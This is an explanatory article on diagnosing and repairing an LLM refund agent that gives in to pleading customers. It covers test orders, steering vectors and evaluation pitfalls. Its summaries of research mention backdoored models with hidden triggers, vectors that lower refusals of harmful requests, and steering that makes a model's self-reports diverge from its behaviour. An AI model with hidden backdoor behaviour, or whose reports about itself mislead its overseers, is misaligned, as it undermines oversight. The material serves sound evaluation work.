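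*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) offers some evidence that training can install a habit directly. Training the OLMo 2 1B model on four trillion tokens of general text did not produce the usual first-person statements about being an AI, but a much smaller amount of fine-tuning did. The paper calls the result a policy rather than a belief. However, before fine-tuning, the model could already write a chatbot character that talks this way when a story needed one, so fine-tuning may only have selected that character.

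One problem with this reply is that ordinary false beliefs can be stubborn too. A model trained on documents that gave the wrong baking temperature often defended it when corrected, and nobody would call that a tendency. Tendencies differ from ordinary false beliefs mostly in breadth. The baking belief affects answers about cakes, while a belief about the assistant's character can affect almost anything the model writes. Breadth is a matter of degree, so some cases will fall in between.

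The usual test is also ambiguous in these cases. To test whether the refund agent has a false belief about its character, a tester could add the line "you are an assistant who keeps to the policy when customers plead". If the agent then refuses the refund, the line may have corrected that belief, or the agent may have followed the line as an instruction.

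## Choosing a repair and checking it

When an agent is too lenient with customers who plead, an engineer can rerun it a few times, changing one thing each time, to narrow down the cause enough to choose a first repair. The engineer doesn't have to settle whether the leniency is a belief or a habit.

### The order of tests

The first step is to rerun the failing case about ten times without changing anything. If the agent gets it right on some runs, the failure is unstable, and almost any later change will seem to fix it some of the time. Failures that recur on every run go through four tests.

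1. Supply the fact. Search the log to see whether the current policy was already in the context, then add it and rerun.
2. Ask the model to state the facts. In a separate run from the same point, ask for the fare type, the purchase date and the time limit. The questions have to cover every fact that could change the right action, such as insurance.
3. Vary the pressure with the facts fixed. Keep the ticket and the policy, but have the customer ask once, calmly.
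4. State the next sub-goal, for example "first work out whether this ticket is inside the refund window". Name the step but not its result.

Facts come first because an agent without the policy has no good basis for deciding how to treat any customer, so a correct response to a calm one would be luck. The sub-goal comes last because a reminder to check the window might also help an agent resist a plea. Improvement after the reminder points to a failure of use only if the agent has already failed with a calm customer.

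| Test | Result | Repair to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun unchanged | Right on some runs | Sample the decision several times and take the most common one | The agent can already reach the right decision |
| Supply the fact | Right, and the fact had been absent | Add it to the prompt or fix the document search | Text is quick to add and easy to update |
| Supply the fact | Right only once an older version is gone | Delete the outdated document | The two versions compete |
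| Supply the fact | Right, although the fact was already there | Repeat it just before the decision | The agent uses the fact when it is close to the decision |
| Ask for the facts | States one wrongly | Present the record in a simpler form | A firmer agent would act on the same misreading |
| Vary the pressure | Right with a calm customer | A clearer instruction, then steering or fine-tuning | The facts are in place, so the tendency has to change |
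| State the sub-goal | Right | Split the task into steps, or let code apply the rule | The agent can do the step but doesn't choose it |
| All of them | Still wrong | Send such cases to a person | The tests have found no cause to repair |

The same order works for a model that answers questions from memory. Here the pressure might be a user who insists on a wrong answer, and the sub-goal might be the first of the two facts needed to answer the question.

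### A hundred wrong refunds

In an invented example, an airline gathers 100 cases in which its agent paid a refund it should have refused. When the engineer supplies the current policy, 35 of the failures disappear. Another 40 persist even though the agent states the policy correctly. Of those 40, 25 disappear when the customer stops pleading, and 15 disappear only when the engineer states the sub-goal. The other 25 of the 100 are unstable.

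| Repair | Most it can fix alone | Failures left |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy in the context | 35 | 65 |
| More firmness, through an instruction, steering or training | 25 | 75 |
| Splitting the task into steps | 15 | 85 |
| Taking the most common of several decisions | 25 | 75 |

These figures are upper limits because they assume that each repair works every time on the failures it suits, which real repairs don't. Taking the most common decision, for instance, fixes an unstable failure only if the agent is right more often than it is wrong. But an imperfect repair for a common cause can fix more failures than a perfect repair for a rare one. If the document search delivers the new policy only 60% of the time, it fixes 21 failures, while splitting the task would fix 15 even if it worked every time.

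Suppose the engineer skips the tests. In many of the transcripts, a customer pleads and the agent pays, so the engineer decides that the agent is too soft and spends a month on a firmness vector. The vector can repair at most 25 of the failures, but it will appear to repair many more.

Part of the extra credit comes from the unstable failures. If the agent gets these right half the time, rerunning them unchanged would "repair" 12 or 13 of them, so a vector with no effect would get the same credit.

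The 35 failures in which the agent lacked the policy are a more serious problem. In the invented figures given earlier for a firmness vector, an agent without the policy refused 10% of customers before steering and 69% after, whether or not the airline owed them a refund. At those rates, the 35 wrong payments came from about 39 ineligible customers, and steering would reduce the wrong payments to 12. But if the agent also lacked the policy for another 39 customers who were owed a refund, steering would raise wrong refusals among them from 4 to 27, leaving the total number of errors unchanged. The airline's list of failures would not show the new errors, because it contains no customers who should have been paid.

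The opposite mistake, treating every failure as a missing policy, does less harm. An engineer who makes it will fix 35 failures, but might spend weeks rewording a policy that the agent can already recite.

A count of 25 in a sample of 100 is uncertain by about eight either way, so 25 failures from pleading and 15 from poor reasoning are weak evidence that pleading causes more failures. A failure can also have more than one cause. Some agents that lacked the policy may give in to a plea once they have it, so the engineer should run the tests again after each repair.

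For a rule this simple, the airline could also make the payment tool check the ticket. That would block all 100 payments, whatever their cause, but it wouldn't repair the agent, which might still promise the customer a refund.

### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

Steering can make a model's writing worse without this showing up in its score on a standard multiple-choice benchmark, which engineers often use to check that a repair that seems to work has not otherwise harmed the model. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) reported this finding from steering experiments on 16 models of up to 8 billion weights. Each model had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on.

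It is easy to see how this could happen. A multiple-choice answer can be a single token, and it stays right as long as the right letter remains the most probable. A written answer contains hundreds of tokens, and each one affects those after it. Suppose steering gives every token a 0.5% chance of going badly wrong. The one-token answer is then spoiled 0.5% of the time, while an answer of 200 tokens contains at least one bad token with probability

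1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63% of the time. The model can recover from some of these errors, but the benchmark would barely register any of them.

A narrow score can also hide damage to the model's free-form writing. Researchers often judge the removal of a backdoor by how rarely the planted behaviour still appears, so a model that writes nonsense instead counts as repaired. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture* regrades such repairs on two models, sorting each output as good, strange, wrong or refused. Steering's apparent success fell from 95% to 46% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 75% to 28% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both models are old and removing a backdoor is an unusual task, but the same mistake is easy to make elsewhere. If the airline counts only wrong payments, for example, it will rate an agent as successful even when the agent sends a pleading customer the same sentence five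 times.

### A strength set in chat

Engineers usually choose the strength of a steering vector by testing it in ordinary chat, with one question and one reply per test. Agents work in a different format, such as the common ReAct format, in which the model writes a thought, calls a tool, reads the result and continues. In *Present but Rescaled*, Pinto (2026) tested whether a vector has the same effect in both settings.

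He gave each model the same requests in chat and as an agent with one simple tool, and added the same vector at the same strengths. The main vector made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. The measure is the ratio

T = change in refusals as an agent / change in refusals in chat

so T = 1 means that the effect carries over unchanged. Each model answered about 200 requests, and Pinto compared the vector with five random ones of the same size. Six models gave a usable result.

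T was 2.00 on Gemma-2-9B (95% interval 1.68 to 2.43), 1.41 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.43 on Yi-1.5-9B (0.29 to 0.60). On the other three models it was between 1.14 and 1.26, with intervals that included 1. A strength that changes refusals by 30 points in chat would therefore change them by about 60 points in the Gemma agent and 13 in the Yi agent. The effect clearly shrank only in Yi, so the evidence that it can shrink is weaker than the evidence that it varies between models.

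A vector that makes a model refuse harmless requests is more like the airline's firmness vector. On Qwen2.5-7B, its effect was at least 3.68 times as large in the agent as in chat, and the true ratio may be higher because the agent was already refusing almost everything. On Llama-3.1-8B, its effect in the agent was only about 6% of its effect in chat. An airline that set its vector's strength in chat could end up with an agent that refuses nearly every customer, or with one that still gives in.

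Reading the activations would not have revealed the problem. In the three models where Pinto measured it, the push along the vector's direction was 0.83 to 1.16 times as strong in the agent as in chat, so nearly the same push had a different effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, the change in effect came almost entirely from the ReAct format, before the agent had read any tool result. The change is also a problem for Bigelow and colleagues' formula, in which each unit of steering strength always adds the same amount to the log odds. When Pinto fitted that formula to Qwen, its prediction for the vector that induces refusals was wrong by 67 percentage points.

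Pinto scored what the agents wrote, not whether they completed a task, and the tool always returned the same value. The exact ratios probably won't hold for a real refund desk, but the ratios differ so much between models that an engineer has little reason to trust a strength set in chat.

### What a model reports and what it does

An engineer who wants a quick check on a tendency might ask the model about it. After making the refund agent firmer, for example, the engineer could ask the agent how likely it is to bend a rule for a distressed customer. In the second test in the table, the question is about the ticket, not the agent.

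In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (October 2026), Kocielnik, Song and colleagues examined whether such answers change together with behaviour. They steered four open models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, and measured how the models played two games of risk and answered two questionnaires under the same vector. In the games, the models turned over cards or pumped up a balloon for a reward they could lose by going too far. The questionnaires were designed for people, one on personality and one on willingness to take risks.

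They made the vectors in nine ways. Some came from descriptions of a risk-taking or cautious person, some from instructions for one of the games, and some from the model's own choices in a game. For each vector, they measured the difference between adding it and subtracting it, and compared this with the differences that random vectors produced. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average for random vectors.

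| Source of the vector | Changed play in the games | Changed questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a person | 0 of 40 combinations | 31 of 40 combinations |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions for the game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

Steering with a vector made from descriptions can make a model describe itself as a risk-taker while it plays just as cautiously as before. At up to eight times the strength used in the main experiments, these vectors changed how the model played the games no more than random vectors did.

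Instructions for the game seem to be the exception because they changed both, but much of their effect on play may have been a push towards bigger numbers, which means more risk in both games. Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve simpler directions, most of them related to choosing larger quantities, from these vectors, and only 32% of the effect remained. A firmness vector could likewise do little more than push the model towards the word "no".

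The vectors made from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect after the same removal, but they kept only 7% of their effect on the game they were not made from. They changed how a model played one game without changing its general willingness to take risks.

The two kinds of change were separate enough to combine in the same or opposite directions. Kocielnik and colleagues added one vector that changes how much risk a model takes in play and another that changes how much risk it reports in its answers. When both vectors pointed the same way, reported and actual risk moved together in 91% of cases. When the researchers reversed the vector for answers, reported and actual risk moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89% of cases, depending on the model, with the model describing itself as more careful while taking more risk, for example.

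The models were small and the games simple, and the researchers took the outcomes from the probabilities of the possible answers instead of letting the models write. The result still matters for the earlier evidence on steering, because Bigelow and colleagues asked models whether they would say certain statements, which is closer to a questionnaire than to a card game. The close fit they found between steering strength and behaviour may therefore not extend to decisions. The usual way to make a firmness vector also closely resembles one of the methods that changed only the questionnaire answers. The airline can find out whether its vector works only by having customers plead with the agent and counting the refunds.

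### What a finished repair must show

The repair must first succeed on cases that the engineer did not use to make or tune it. The airline has 25 failures caused by pleading. If the engineer tunes on 12 and keeps 13 for the test, a repair that still fails 10% of the time will pass all 13 with probability 0.9¹³, or about 25%. With 30 new cases the chance falls to 4%, so the airline will need to simulate more customers. These simulated customers should also plead in new ways, such as getting angry or describing an illness, and ask the agent to bend other rules, such as a baggage fee, because the repair might work only for refunds.

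Performance elsewhere must also stay the same. Goyal and Daumé point out in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that researchers have rarely tested this for steering, especially for behaviours close to the one they want to change. They distinguish such behaviours from fluency and unrelated abilities, which need their own tests. For a firmness repair, the closest behaviour is giving refunds to customers who are owed them. The test should therefore include equal numbers of eligible and ineligible customers who plead, and compare the model's replies in the same conversations before and after the repair.

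A repaired agent also needs a check that it still asks questions. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, made vectors for five traits of an agent, including persistence and eagerness to use tools, and tested them in 1,800 runs of a Qwen model. All five mostly changed whether the agent acted alone or turned to the user. The autonomy vector cut the agent's questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per task. A repair that stops an agent from giving up could also stop it from asking for a missing purchase date.

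These tests should use the exact steering strength the agent will run with. Without steering, Yap's agent called no tools in 38% of tasks. The vector for tool use raised that share to 58% at strength 2 but lowered it to 26% at strength 3.

The engineer also needs to check free-form output by reading or grading complete conversations for errors, repetition and invented facts, as well as for the final decision. When the refund agent correctly refuses, it should also give the customer the right reason.

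Finally, the test has to use the real deployment setting, with the same prompt format, tools, serving software and conversation length. Serving software can matter because models usually store what they have computed for earlier tokens and reuse it at later turns. *Improving Activation Steering* (2026) describes how this spoils long conversations. The stored numbers already include the effect of the vector, and as the model keeps reusing them, a small disturbance grows into incoherent text over several turns. Pinto avoided this problem by reprocessing the whole conversation at every turn, which many companies would find too expensive. His ratios therefore leave out this kind of damage, which might affect a refund agent by its fiftieth turn.

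Whether the vector works can also depend on when the software adds it. Yap's autonomy vector had a large effect when he added it at every token, including the prompt, but none when he added it only while the model was writing. An airline that changes its serving software or its agent's prompt format after the test should repeat the test.
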